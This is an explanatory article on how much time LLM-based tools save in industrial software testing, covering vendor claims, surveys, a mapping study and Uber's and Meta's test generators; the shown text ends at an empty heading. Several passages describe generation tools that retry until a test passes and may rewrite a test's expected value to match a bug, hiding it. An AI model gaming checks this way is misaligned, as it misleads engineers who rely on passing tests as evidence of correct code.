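# Time savings from AI tools in industrial software testing, and how they compare with what was promised

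## Testing work and where AI tools enter it

Software testers check whether a program does what its makers and users need it to do. Besides running the program and looking for errors, they spend much of their time deciding what to check, writing the checks down, turning them into scripts, working out why a script failed, and repairing old scripts after the program has changed. Companies now use AI tools for all of these tasks. Most of the tools are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code that can write both on request. Companies expect the tools to save time and money and make testers' work more satisfying.

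A tool can only save time on the tasks it takes over. To see what testing involves, suppose a web shop adds a small feature: customers who enter the code SPRING10 at checkout get 10 percent off any order of €50 or more, once per customer, until the end of March.

### One feature, from plan to upkeep

Testing starts with deciding where to put the effort. The price rule gets most of the attention because a wrong price loses the shop money on every order, while a badly placed message does little harm. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic curriculum of an international board that certifies testers, assigns this planning to a test management role and the technical work to a testing role, though one person may fill both. Before any test exists, a tester can find problems in the rule by asking whether the €50 includes shipping or whether a cancelled order uses up the code. The answers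 become acceptance criteria, the conditions the feature must meet before the people who asked for it will accept it.

The tester writes test cases from the criteria. A test case is a set of inputs and steps with an expected result, which a person or a program then runs. The simplest one here is to put €60 of goods in the cart, enter SPRING10 and expect a total of €54. Nobody can try every possible order, so the skill lies in choosing the inputs. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, so testers try both €49.99, which should get no discount, and €50.00, which should. A stricter version of the technique also tries €50.01. If a programmer types "equal to 50" instead of "50 or more", the first two amounts still give the right result, but €50.01 doesn't. Further cases cover an expired code, a misspelled code and a second attempt by the same customer.

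A person can run all of these by hand, clicking through the shop. Automating them means writing a script that prepares the cart, applies the code and compares the total with the expected one. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing practice at Google, Bender divides automated testing into writing tests, running them and reacting to failures. Machines can run the tests thousands of times a day, and people step in when one fails. Running automated tests faster therefore saves mostly computer time and waiting, because the human work is in writing tests and reacting to failures.

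After the run, someone has to read the failures. If a test expects €54 and gets €60, the price calculation may be wrong. But the test may also have run in April, when the shop should refuse the code, or the test server may have lost its connection to the customer database. Testers call a failure that is not caused by a bug in the product a false positive, and each one takes time to rule out. If the bug is real, the tester writes a report with the steps, the expected and actual totals, and the logs, so that a developer can reproduce the problem. Once the developer has fixed it, the tester reruns the failed test to confirm the fix.

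After the feature ships, the team keeps the discount tests and reruns them whenever somebody changes the checkout, to make sure nothing that worked before has broken. Tests used this way are regression tests. ISTQB calls them strong candidates for automation because teams run them many times and their number tends to grow with every release.

Test scripts also need upkeep. If a designer renames the "Apply" button "Redeem", a script that looks for "Apply" fails even though the shop still works, and somebody has to repair the script. Other failures depend on timing. A script might enter SPRING10, wait one second and read the total. If the server takes slightly longer on a busy afternoon, the script reads the old total of €60 and the test fails, but ten minutes later it passes. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails when the code has not changed is called a flaky test. Bender warns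 that even a few flaky tests among a couple of hundred become a serious drain, because engineers must look for a cause each time one fails. Engineers who stop trusting their tests begin to work around them.

### Unit, API, interface and acceptance tests

A test can check the same discount rule at several levels of the program. A unit test is a short program that checks one small piece of code in isolation. Here it would call the price calculation directly with the number 60 and check that the result is 54, without a shop, browser or customer. It runs in a fraction of a second.

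An API test works one layer up. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests through which one program uses another, and the test sends the shop's server the same requests that the checkout page would send. The script must create a cart, keep the cart number the server returns, add goods to that cart and only then apply the code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) stress in their research survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that such a test is a sequence of steps, each of which may depend on the result of an earlier one. That makes it harder to generate than a few separate input values.

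A graphical-interface test uses the shop as a customer would. A script opens a real browser, types SPRING10 into the box and presses the button. Because the test exercises everything at once, it breaks easily. *Test Pyramid* (Fowler, 2012) describes such tests as "brittle, expensive to write, and time consuming to run". It recommends a pyramid with many unit tests at the bottom, fewer API tests in the middle and only a few graphical-interface tests at the top.

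Acceptance tests are classified by their purpose, which is to show that the feature meets the needs of the business and its customers. A team can carry them out at any depth. The marketing manager may try the discount code by hand, or a script may check it through the API. Many teams write acceptance tests in a fixed format of plain sentences: *given* a cart worth €60, *when* the customer enters SPRING10, *then* the total is €54. Fowler complains that teams often confuse tests that customers can read with tests that run through the screen.

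Developers normally write the unit tests for their own code. Where a company has a separate test team, that team usually tests the whole system, and business staff or intended users do the acceptance testing. This division varies by company, and Bender notes that developers commonly write tests even where the quality department is large. One reason to have other people do some of the testing is that a developer who misreads "€50 or more" as "more than €50" will probably build the same misreading into the unit test, which will then pass despite the error.

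Because of this division of labour, the time a developer saves on unit tests does not show how much time a tester would save on browser scripts and bug reports. Researchers sometimes study only one of the two groups. *Expectations vs Reality* (Karhu, Kasurinen and Smolander, 2025), for instance, reviewed studies of AI adoption among testing specialists and excluded those that focused on developers.

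### Why a test can run everything and check nothing

Here is the price rule as a short function in the programming language Python:

```
def price_after_code(total):
    price = total
    if total >= 50:
        price = total * 0.9
    return price
```

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. The function has four executable lines below its heading. A test with a €20 order runs three of them, or 75 percent. A test with a €60 order runs all four, so that test alone reaches 100 percent.

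If the €60 test calls the function but ignores the result, coverage is still 100 percent, and the test passes whatever price comes out, as long as the program does not crash. The line of a test that compares the actual result with the expected one is called an assertion, and Kanat-Alexander argues in *Understanding Software* that without one, the code has not been tested at all.

Proper assertions help, but tests with full coverage can still miss a bug. If the programmer types `>` instead of `>=`, tests with €60 and €20 orders and correct expected prices still run every line and take both outcomes of the "if". Both tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly €50 pays full price. Coverage is even less help with missing code. The function doesn't enforce the "once per customer" condition, and if no other part of the shop does either, no coverage figure will reveal the gap, because there is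 no line to run.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is correct. For the €60 order, the oracle is the number 54, which the tester worked out from the shop's rule. An oracle can also be a person's judgement or the output of an older version of the program. An oracle taken from the code being tested can carry over a bug. If a tester runs the faulty function with `>` on 50, sees that it returns 50, and writes a test that expects 50, the test passes and may raise coverage. But the expected value is wrong, so the test will fail when somebody repairs the function. Liang and colleagues describe the same problem with a sorting function, where a test copied from a faulty implementation preserves the fault.

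Such a test can still be useful to a team that is about to reorganise its old checkout code and wants to know only whether anything changes. Today's behaviour is a sensible oracle for that purpose, but it does not establish whether that behaviour is right. Oracles can also be too strict. A test that requires the exact message "Code applied!" will fail when marketing changes it to "Discount added", even though nobody ever specified the wording.

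### What an LLM-based tool does

LLMs can enter at every stage of this work. ISTQB's *CT GenAI Syllabus v1.0* (2025), the board's curriculum on testing with generative AI, lists uses from the analysis of requirements to the drafting of bug reports. For the discount code they would look roughly like this:

| Task | What the tool takes in | What it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The written rule | Open questions, such as whether €50 includes shipping |
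| Writing test cases | The acceptance criteria | Draft cases with inputs and expected totals |
| Automating | A test case in plain language and details of the page or API | A script for the browser or the server |
| Running | A code change and the list of existing tests | The tests that the change is most likely to affect |
| Reading failures | Logs and screenshots | A probable cause, with similar failures grouped together |
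| Reporting bugs | The failed test and its log | A draft report with steps to reproduce the bug |
| Keeping old tests working | The broken script and the new page | A script that looks for "Redeem" |

Tools that write tests mostly work in a loop. Ordinary software around the LLM first collects the function, the code it depends on, some existing tests as a pattern and perhaps the written requirement. It sends these to the LLM with an instruction, and the LLM returns one or more candidate tests. The software then tries to run them. If a run fails, for example because a test refers to a module that does not exist, the software sends the error message back to the LLM, which writes a new version. The loop ends when the test runs or the tool reaches its limit of attempts. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of 178 publications, treats the method as an interaction between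 project context, candidate tests and feedback from checking them.

Running a generated test is much better at catching broken code than wrong expectations. An LLM generates text that is plausible given its training and the request, so it may write a test for a rule that nobody made, such as that SPRING10 must not apply to gift cards. That test would fail on a shop that works correctly. Like a human tester, the tool then can't tell from the failure alone whether the fault lies in the test, the program, the test server or somebody's reading of the requirement.

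Retrying can make matters worse by hiding a bug that a test has caught. Suppose the LLM correctly writes a test that expects €45 for a €50 order, and the faulty function returns €50. If the tool simply retries until the test passes, it can change the expected value to 50, which hides the bug. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that repairing a test's setup and revising its expected result call for different evidence. A tool has an independent source for the right price only if it has the written rule as well as the code, and even then the rule must be clear and the tool must follow it. In either case, a person who knows what the shop intended may need to check the result, which takes time.

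### A chat window or a company-wide pipeline

A tester can use an LLM without preparation. She pastes the discount rule into a chat assistant, asks for test cases, deletes the ones that make no sense and copies the rest into the team's test plan. The effort and the benefit are both hers, and a teammate may work quite differently.

To build a company-wide pipeline, a company connects the LLM to its code store and test servers. A developer's change to the checkout code, for example, then automatically triggers test generation, and the surviving tests go to that developer's review queue. ISTQB similarly distinguishes chatbots from LLM applications that organisations build into their test tools. Coding agents fall between the two, because an individual developer starts them but they search the code, write tests, run them and retry on their own.

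A time figure means something different for a chat assistant than for a pipeline. With a chat assistant, nearly all the human effort falls on the person who saves the time. A pipeline needs engineers to build it, connect it to each team's systems and keep it running, and it spreads the reviewing over many developers. A saving per test that looks trivial to one tester may add up to a lot across thousands of changes a week, and so may the time reviewers spend rejecting poor tests.

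### Gross and net time saving

Suppose a tester would need 60 minutes to write twelve test cases for SPRING10, and an LLM drafts them in one. The gross time saving is the time a person would have spent on the work the tool did, here 60 minutes. The net time saving is the gross saving minus the time people spend on prompting, reviewing, repairing, maintaining and setting up. If the tester spends 5 minutes on the request, 20 on checking the cases and 10 on correcting wrong totals, 25 minutes remain before she subtracts any share of the setup and maintenance time. The "time efficiency" measure in ISTQB's generative-AI syllabus compares the time an AI needs to generate test cases with the time a human would need to write equivalent ones, but leaves out the time spent checking them.

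Both figures depend on a measurement or estimate of what would have happened without the tool. The 60 minutes above is an estimate. Without the tool, the tester might have written six good cases in half an hour and gone on to other work. In that case the tool replaced only 30 minutes of labour, and she lost five minutes because she spent 35 prompting, checking and correcting. She does have twelve cases instead of six, and the extra cases may be worth having, but they are a gain in testing and not in time.

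Often such numbers come only from self-reports, which are tool users' own estimates or opinions of an effect rather than measurements of it. A tester might say in a survey that the assistant saves her an hour a day, but unless she has timed herself on similar work without it, she is guessing how long that work would take.

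## Expected benefits and benefits observed in practice

Companies that sell AI testing tools promise to cut testing time by half or more, and in most surveys a majority of respondents expect AI to change how they test. When researchers asked testers what had improved, the testers reported smaller and vaguer gains. Part of this gap is real, and part comes from how the survey questions were worded and where the researchers looked.

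### What vendors promise

ACCELQ (2026), which sells a no-code test automation platform, offers to "reduce testing time by 70%". It also promises maintenance cycles 30 to 40% shorter and test writing that takes minutes instead of hours. It cites no study or customer for these figures, and it does not define "testing time" or say what the savings are measured against. If the baseline is fully manual testing, ordinary scripts without AI would account for much of the saving.

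The two percentages are also hard to reconcile. ACCELQ says maintenance is usually the most time-consuming phase of automation. If it takes half the team's testing time, a 40 percent cut there saves 20 percent of the total, and the team could reach 70 percent only if all its other testing work disappeared. ACCELQ also advises customers to check generated tests against the requirements, have engineers and developers review them, and have a person approve every automated change. These steps are sensible, but a net figure would have to subtract the time they take.

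Perforce, which owns the testing products Perfecto and BlazeMeter and the test-data product Delphix, makes a similar promise. Perfecto's *The Trade-Offs of AI-Powered Testing* (2026) includes the line "Boost Testing Efficiency by 50-70%" among survey results in which 51 percent of organisations reported higher total costs. Perforce does not define efficiency either. If it means work done per hour, a gain of 50 to 70 percent would cut the time needed for the same work by 33 to 41 percent.

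These hopes predate the current tools. In 2017, King and colleagues surveyed people in the industry about AI and automated testing, and 88 percent expected a significant impact between 2019 and 2025. Karhu and colleagues, who cite that survey, concluded in April 2025 that the industry was "not there yet". The prediction was vague, though, since AI could change automated testing a great deal without saving time.

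### Who uses the tools

Karhu and colleagues compare two figures from Perforce's *2025 State of Continuous Testing* (2025) to show how far adoption lags behind interest. Over 75 percent of respondents called AI-driven testing a pivotal part of their 2025 strategy, but only 16 percent had adopted AI in testing. In the previous year's edition, 11 percent were using AI techniques and 48 percent were interested but had not started using them.

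The gap is probably smaller than that comparison suggests. Perforce gives the first figure as "over 75%" in one passage and "nearly 60%" in its key takeaways, and no value in the accompanying chart exceeds 59 percent. The chart shows which trends respondents expected to affect their testing strategy in the coming year, and a test manager can expect AI to matter without planning to buy any. The 16 percent comes from a separate question about practices the organisation had already adopted. The comparison is therefore between a forecast for 2025 and actual adoption in 2024, and some gap is normal for any new technology.

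Newer surveys report far more use, but the figures depend heavily on what counts as use. The largest is Capgemini's *World Quality Report 2025-26* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 executives in 23 countries. Capgemini and its subsidiary Sogeti sell testing services, and their partner OpenText sells testing software. Sim, in *Bridging the Gap Between AI Hype and Testing Applications*, reports on a survey of more than 300 testing professionals by Leapwork, which sells a test automation tool. BrowserStack (2026), which sells a platform for running tests, surveyed more than 250 heads of testing. The table gives a broad and a strict measure of adoption from each survey.

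| Survey | Generous measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perforce, 2025 edition | Expected AI to affect their testing strategy: nearly 60 or over 75 percent | Had adopted AI in testing: 16 percent |
| Capgemini | Had at least a pilot project: 88 percent | Were extending AI across the organisation: 15 percent |
| Leapwork, reported by Sim | Used or explored AI in at least one testing activity: 65 percent | Used it across key testing activities: 12.6 percent |
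| BrowserStack | Used AI in testing: 94 percent | Had reached full autonomy: 12 percent |

The strict figures are close together partly by coincidence, because Perforce counted any adoption and BrowserStack counted only testing that runs without people. A generous measure can reach 94 percent because it takes so little to qualify; one tester who pastes requirements into a chat assistant may be enough. Some companies also get AI without choosing it separately. In Perfecto's *The Role of AI in Testing* (2026), 44 percent of organisations used AI built into existing platforms, and 31 percent used tools designed around AI.

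Capgemini's results suggest that many companies stall after a first trial. In its 2025 survey, 43 percent of respondents described their use of generative AI as experimental, and 30 percent used it routinely on several projects. The share who neither used it nor had immediate plans to do so fell from 31 percent in 2023 to 4 percent in 2024, then rose to 11 percent in 2025. Asked about obstacles, 64 percent named the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing workflows, and 51 percent named a lack of proven uses. In Leapwork's survey, 54 percent said they had no time to experiment and build confidence in the tools.

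### How much users say they gained

Capgemini also asked how much generative AI had improved testing productivity, and reports an average of 19 percent. Only 316 of the 2,000 respondents answered this question, all of them test managers or quality engineers who had used AI. They chose from five bands: about half (52 percent) chose an improvement of 10 to 30 percent, a third chose 1 to 9 percent, and only 3 percent chose the top band of over 50 percent.

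This is far below what the vendors advertise. If productivity means work done per hour, a 19 percent gain cuts the time needed for the same work by about 16 percent, and the 40-hour team would still need nearly 34 hours. But Capgemini asked for an overall judgement of "both effectiveness and efficiency", so a respondent could report a gain because the tests were better, even if they took as long as before. Many answers were probably rough guesses, since only 52 percent of the 1,758 respondents who had used AI evaluated it by whether tasks took less time or effort than before.

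Buyers tend to sound more satisfied. Perforce's *State of DevOps Report* (2026) draws on an online survey of 820 people involved in DevOps, the practice of joining software development and operations into one process. In announcing the results, Perforce (2026) highlighted that 74 percent found AI met or exceeded their expectations. More than half of the respondents held C-level jobs, such as chief executive or chief technology officer, and all had some influence on purchases, so they were partly judging their own decisions. Probably few of them spent their days repairing test scripts.

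Forrester, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, interviewed 37 enterprise customers of AI testing platforms. According to its *Beyond The Wave*, these customers had automated on average 51 to 60 percent of their tests, compared with about 25 percent in the industry historically. They estimated that AI had increased automation by 21 to 30 percent over traditional tools. Some reported double-digit cuts in the effort of writing and maintaining scripts. Teams with old systems or little experience of automation gained less. On average, customers scored the platforms 2.2 out of 5 for how close they came to working without people.

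All 37 said they would choose the same platform again, but Forrester spoke only to companies that were still using one, so the sample excludes any that had tried a platform and given up. The share of automated tests is also an indirect measure of time saved, because a script saves labour only if it replaces a check that someone used to make by hand.

### Sorting observed benefits from expected ones

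These surveys often fail to separate the benefits people have observed from those they expect. In their mapping study, Karhu and colleagues collected studies of AI in industrial testing and separated the two.

The researchers searched in October and November 2024 for work published since 2020. Their first query combined terms for AI with terms for testing and returned 17,600 results in Google Scholar and more than 30,000 in the Scopus database. Many of the papers were not about AI. Some matched only because "artificial intelligence" appeared in a reference or in the name of a research institute or journal. When the researchers dropped that phrase, the Scopus count fell below 2,500. They then tightened the query or searched for fixed phrases such as "AI in software testing", and got seven sets of results with 731 entries in total. Screening the titles left 473, and removing duplicates left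 378. Reading abstracts cut the list to between 20 and 30, and reading the papers in full cut it to 17.

Nine of the 17 sources are peer-reviewed papers, six are theses, one is a report and one is a published round-table discussion among experts. Nine of the 17 date from 2024. Nearly all the researchers collected their material through interviews or questionnaires, often with few participants.

Karhu and colleagues concentrated on the results sections of the 17 papers, which describe what participants did and saw, and labelled passages by subject. They took expected benefits partly from the discussions and conclusions. They ignored benefits mentioned only in summaries of earlier literature. They decided to compare expectation with reality only during the analysis, after noticing complaints about the gap in several papers, and then divided both the uses of AI and its benefits into actual and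 expected. Their method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work, so another team might have classified some of the material differently.

This is their table of benefits, with the number of studies they cite for each:

| Benefit | Studies in which it was observed | Studies in which it was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings | 4 | 6 |
| Higher productivity and efficiency | 4 | 6 |
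| Better test coverage | 3 | 4 |
| Better use of staff and equipment | 2 | 1 |
| Better quality | 1 | 6 |
| Greater accuracy and precision | 1 | 4 |
| Testing accessible to more people | 1 | 4 |
| Cost savings | 0 | 4 |
| Higher job satisfaction | 0 | 3 |
| Better communication | 0 | 3 |

Time savings are better supported by evidence from practice than several other expected benefits. No study observed lower costs, more satisfying work or better communication, and only one observed an improvement in quality.

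The four studies that report time savings are weak support for what companies now expect from LLMs. Three of them, papers by Gutiérrez (2020) and Barenkamp and colleagues (2020) and a thesis by Ahven (2022), date from before LLM-based testing tools were common. The fourth is a thesis by Laine (2024). The studies also describe different things as saved time. Gutiérrez reported a shorter testing process and faster development. Barenkamp and colleagues reported that teams found bugs earlier, which may save work later but doesn't itself shorten a task. Ahven reported faster feedback, which can mean that testers wait less for results without doing less work.

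Ahven's thesis describes a company that had to run thousands of test cases on physical devices. An AI system took over the manual job of assigning tests to devices and adapted when the devices changed. This saved work, but the system was custom-built for one customer, and an LLM that drafts test cases does a quite different task.

Laine's thesis, the only recent one of the four, adds one benefit, faster troubleshooting. Just one of its 15 interviewees had used AI for work.

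### Testers who saw no time saving

Some testers told researchers that AI saved them little or no time. Karhu and colleagues quote an interviewee from Purovesi's 2024 thesis on AI in test automation who thought that "it takes more time than it saves". The interviewee explained that people were still studying and building the tools, so the time may have gone into setup that would bring savings later. Another did not think AI sped things up much yet, and said that much depended on whether a company had its own installation, on which it could use its own data.

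In a 2024 thesis by Jauhiainen, one respondent found test cases easy to create with AI but difficult and slow to change or fine-tune afterwards. Some of Laine's interviewees were sceptical because earlier tools, unrelated to LLMs, had added work such as data entry and at best left the total amount of work unchanged.

Karhu and colleagues write that only six studies reported actual benefits, but the "observed" column of their table cites eight. The two extra studies are the theses by Jauhiainen and Purovesi, which the table lists under higher productivity and efficiency. Elsewhere the researchers cite the same two theses for respondents who felt that efficiency had improved only a little. So a study could appear in the "observed" column because of a slight improvement, even if other participants thought AI had lost them time, as in Purovesi's thesis. The column shows how many studies contain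 a favourable observation, but not how large the gain was or how many people shared it.

The researchers' rules for choosing studies have the opposite effect. They excluded research on developers, experiments that focused on technology, such as comparisons of AI tools, and studies whose data came from sources other than people. A company might run a test generator on thousands of code changes and count how many of the tests its engineers keep. A paper reporting this could be excluded on all three grounds, because the users are developers, the paper presents a new tool and the figures come from the company's code repository. Much of the measured evidence from company deployments is of this kind. The study is therefore a better guide to what testing specialists had noticed than to what AI tools had achieved.

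The search also ended in November 2024, so it does not cover the tools that companies adopted in 2025 and 2026. It probably missed some studies of older techniques because it did not use "machine learning" or "deep learning" as search terms. Karhu and colleagues acknowledge that more benefits may exist than they found. They explain that cost savings may have gone unreported because the original researchers did not ask about them, nobody measured them, or participants had no access to financial data. Benefits to satisfaction and communication may also have gone unreported, since researchers seldom find them without asking.

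### Why adoption stays slow

Karhu and Kasurinen (2025) followed up on the low adoption in *Barriers and Enablers of AI Adoption in Software Testing*, analysing what recent industry studies had found to help or hinder adoption. They grouped the factors into management, processes, human resources, technology, data and external influences. A major barrier, in their analysis, was that people did not see the tools as useful or see them produce value.

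That finding makes it harder to explain slow adoption by caution or lack of training alone, since some testers held back because they saw no benefit. But the same study describes organisations experimenting on their own, without industry standards or reference implementations. A team working this way may fail to get value from a tool that works well elsewhere, and companies that wait for proof do not produce the evidence others are waiting for. The follow-up reviews existing studies rather than adding new interviews, so it has many of the same limits as the first study.

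### Users and non-users in 2025

Much of this uncertainty comes from mixing people who have used AI for testing with people who only have an opinion of it. *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the University of Oulu in Finland, separates the two groups. Sixty-four people who test software or work in quality assurance answered it between 15 May and 4 June 2025. Of the 34 who had used generative AI in testing, 16 used it regularly and 18 had experimented with it. All but one of the 30 non-users were interested in trying it.

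The researchers closely read 26 studies to decide which benefits and problems to ask about, and three practitioners tried out the questionnaire before the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with statements, and the researchers counted "somewhat agree" or stronger as agreement. For the risks, respondents chose the three they considered most important.

| Statement or risk | Users (34) | Non-users (30) |
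|---|---|---|
| AI reduces time or effort | 100 percent | 86.7 percent |
| AI generates a wider range of test cases | 100 percent | 83.3 percent |
| AI helps with debugging | 97.1 percent | 70.0 percent |
| Quality depends on the prompt | 94.1 percent | 86.7 percent |
| Results are hard to evaluate or trust | 76.5 percent | 73.3 percent |
| Top-three risk: incorrect results or assertions | 73.5 percent | 60.0 percent |
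| Top-three risk: irrelevant or inaccurate content | 61.8 percent | 46.7 percent |
| Top-three risk: lack of transparency | 26.5 percent | 43.3 percent |

In this survey, users of AI tools were more enthusiastic than non-users, and all 34 users agreed that AI reduces time or effort. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the mapping study, because users should be less enthusiastic than non-users if the tools usually disappoint them. The tools may have improved by mid-2025, or the survey may have attracted mostly people who like generative AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks, LinkedIn and testing communities, and someone who had tried an assistant once and found it useless had little reason to respond.

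The 100 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. It combines users who somewhat agreed that AI saves effort with those who strongly agreed, and neither had to say how much it saves. The difference between users and non-users on that statement comes from four non-users who did not agree, some of whom may have had no opinion. Dasanayake and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the answers as perceptions, not measured improvements.

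Users also chose incorrect results and inaccurate content as leading risks more often than non-users did, while non-users worried more about not being able to see how the AI reached its answer. A third of non-users had no opinion on whether generated tests are easy to maintain, compared with 6 percent of users. Using the tools seems to replace general suspicion with specific complaints about mistakes, although a survey taken at one point in time can't show that the same people changed their minds.

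One testing team lead preferred a few relevant tests to "hundreds of bad or irrelevant test cases". Some users said they had trouble maintaining generated tests or getting the tool to represent situations specific to their organisation. Respondents could have such trouble and still agree that AI reduces effort, because drafting and maintaining tests are separate tasks, and a questionnaire item about "time or effort" doesn't specify which task to consider. Dasanayake and colleagues leave for future research the question of whether AI lowers the total effort of testing or moves it from writing tests to checking and maintaining them.

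## Writing unit tests

LLM-based tools are better suited to writing unit tests than to most other testing work. Unit tests run quickly, so a tool can try many candidates, discard the ones that fail and show an engineer only the rest. Companies can also count how many tests a tool writes and how many the engineers keep, which gives more reliable figures than a survey. Very few of these figures measure time, however.

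Uber's AutoCover writes unit tests in Go, Java, TypeScript and Python. The company released it to its engineers in stages between September 2024 and September 2025. Rastenis, Chou and colleagues report in *Automated Software Test Generation at Industry Scale* (2026) that general coding assistants did not work well enough on Uber's code. In the summer of 2024, GitHub Copilot handled simple cases but could not run the company's build steps, which turn source code into a runnable program and generate some of the code that tests need. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that Uber tried later, could run commands but often stopped before finishing or did not follow Uber's conventions.

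Other companies have had the same problem. *Context Matters* (2026), an account of test generation with an industrial partner, emphasizes the engineering around the LLM more than the wording of the prompt. The tool has to look up the relevant parts of the project, start from a stable skeleton for the test file, and correct routine errors with ordinary program analysis, because repeated LLM retries are expensive.

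### From source file to finished test

AutoCover divides the work among five agents, each an LLM with one job and the tools for it. For the web shop's discount function, an agent called the Preparer reads the code and lists the situations worth testing, such as orders of less than, exactly and more than €50. It also runs the existing tests to see which lines they cover. The Generator then writes candidate tests for the gaps, working on several functions at once. If the test file already has a table of inputs and expected results, the Generator can add a row to it.

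The Executor builds and runs each candidate separately, so the tool can identify which test failed and which lines each test newly covers. Candidates that run go to the Validator, which checks them against Uber's rules for good tests. It rejects "change detectors", which are tests that depend on a program's internal details and so break whenever somebody rewrites the code, even if the program still behaves correctly.

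The Validator also uses mutation testing, which deliberately adds small bugs to the code to check whether the tests fail. In the discount function, it might change `>=` to `>`, a bug that tests with €60 and €20 orders miss despite full coverage. If every test still passes, the tool can request a stricter one. The Fixer edits failing or rejected tests based on their error messages and undoes any edit that makes things worse.

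Engineers receive the surviving tests in one of three ways. They can start AutoCover from the command line. They can let it run unattended across old code, where it sends each team a merge request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. They can also use it in the code editor, where it starts by itself five minutes after the engineer last saved a file and later shows its suggestions as comments with buttons to insert or dismiss them. The engineer hardly has to wait, because the tests are ready before anyone asks for them.

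Some candidate tests never build, while others build but fail, or pass without covering a new line or situation. The Validator rejects some for breaking the rules, and the Fixer stops working on a test after repeated failures. All of this uses computing time but no human effort. People spend time on unsuccessful tests only at the end, when engineers read suggestions they then dismiss or reviewers reject tests in a merge request.

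AutoCover can also discard a correct test, because it counts a test as viable only if it passes and covers a new line or situation. A test that catches a real bug fails and goes to the Fixer. The Fixer may abandon it or change the expected value to match the bug, as can any tool that retries until a test passes. Mutation testing doesn't help, because it only checks whether tests fail when the current code is changed, and a test with the wrong expected value still does. Uber accepted this limit early. *This Year in Uber's AI-Driven Developer Productivity Revolution* (Huda and Smith, 2024) listed a focus on regression tests, which protect today's behaviour, among AutoCover's requirements.

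### How many candidates survive

Meta published similar figures before Uber did. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that added tests to classes for which engineers had already written some. The tool kept a candidate test only if the test built, passed five times in a row and raised coverage. In a trial on two Instagram products, 75 percent of the candidates built, 57 percent passed reliably and 25 percent raised coverage. TestGen-LLM discarded every test that failed on its first run, because it had no way to distinguish a bug in the product from a mistake in the test.

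Meta then used the tool at events where engineers set time aside to write tests. It improved 11.5 percent of the classes it worked on, and engineers accepted 73 percent of its recommendations. If that acceptance rate is combined with the earlier figures, about 18 of every 100 candidate tests would have ended up in Meta's code, though the percentages come from different exercises.

Rastenis and colleagues give AutoCover's results for August and September 2025. The tool produced viable tests at a rate of about 20 percent for Java, 40 percent for Go and 80 percent for Python. Engineers accepted about 44 percent of the viable tests that it showed them in the editor. Multiplying the rates gives a rough idea of what happens to 100 candidates in each language:

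| Language | Candidates | Viable | Kept by an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 100 | 20 | about 9 |
| Go | 100 | 40 | about 18 |
| Python | 100 | 80 | about 35 |

The last column is approximate because the 44 percent is an average across all languages, and Go and Python engineers may differ in how picky they are. The 44 percent also applies only to the editor, while the viability rates cover all three ways of using the tool. Rastenis and colleagues point out that engineers may have used AutoCover on old code that was particularly hard to test, so the rates may be better on new code.

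An engineer never sees 60 of the 100 Go candidates. The 22 or so that she sees but doesn't keep matter more for the time saved, because she may have read them. Suppose she takes two minutes to judge a suggested test and ten minutes to write one herself. Judging 40 tests takes 80 minutes, and the 18 she keeps save her 180 minutes of writing, so she gains 100 minutes. If she could write each test in four minutes, the 18 tests would save only 72 minutes, and she would lose eight. At an acceptance rate of 44 percent, reading every suggestion saves time only if a test takes more than about 2.3 times as long to write as to judge.

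These minutes are invented, since Uber has not published how long engineers spend on a suggestion. In practice, engineers can ignore a comment in the editor with almost no effort, and an explicit acceptance rate doesn't separate tests they ignored from tests they read and disliked.

By Uber's broadest measure, AutoCover generates about 11 percent of all new tests that engineers review and add to the code base. If each of these tests replaced one that an engineer would otherwise have written, and all tests took equally long to write, the gross saving would be about 11 percent of the time Uber spends writing tests. This is a rough ceiling, because some of the tests are probably extra ones. In Uber's user survey, about two thirds of respondents agreed that AI encourages them to add more tests.

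### AutoCover against Cursor and Claude Code

Rastenis and colleagues compared AutoCover with general coding agents on nine pieces of Uber's Go code, which ranged from a simple parser for web addresses to a controller for credit card applications. Each tool had up to 60 minutes per piece and worked without human help. The researchers gave the other agents the same rules and descriptions of Uber's build tools. The table shows the median coverage each tool had reached after a given time.

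| Tool | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCover | 93.2% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Cursor 0.46.8 | 0% | 0% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Cursor 1.7.54 | 0% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Cursor 2.3 | 0% | 0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Code 2.0.75 | 0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 100% |

AutoCover performed far better than Cursor 0.46.8, the current version when Uber was preparing to deploy its tool, but later versions of Cursor closed most of the gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached the same coverage as AutoCover within an hour, which left speed as the main advantage of Uber's tool. That speed saves computer time, which matters to an engineer who is waiting for the tests but not to one who runs the tool in the background. A company that starts today therefore has less reason to build its own generator than Uber had in 2024.

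Two experts who knew Uber's code but had not written the paper rated the tests from AutoCover and from the oldest Cursor version. Both found AutoCover's tests fit to merge, in some cases after light edits, for six of the nine pieces of code. One expert said the same of Cursor's tests for three pieces, and the other for five. Neither expert accepted AutoCover's tests for the other three pieces, though those tests had passed all of its automatic checks. Nobody rated the tests from the newer agents, which had caught up on coverage.

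The user survey had 29 respondents, all of whom had recently generated or accepted at least ten tests. Among the 23 who still used the tool actively, 83 percent agreed that AI-assisted test generation improves productivity. Among the six who had sharply cut back, the figure was 40 percent, probably two of the five who answered the question. Seventy percent of active users rated the quality of the tests as good or excellent, while none of the six did.

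The questions covered AI-assisted test writing in general, including autocomplete and chat, so the answers aren't specific to AutoCover. Respondents also weren't asked how much time it saved. Six wanted the generated tests to match the style of the existing ones, four found them bloated with redundant variables and unnecessary assertions, and four found the tool too slow. Reviewers have to clean up the bloat and odd style, which reduces the net time saved.

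### Where the 21,000 hours came from

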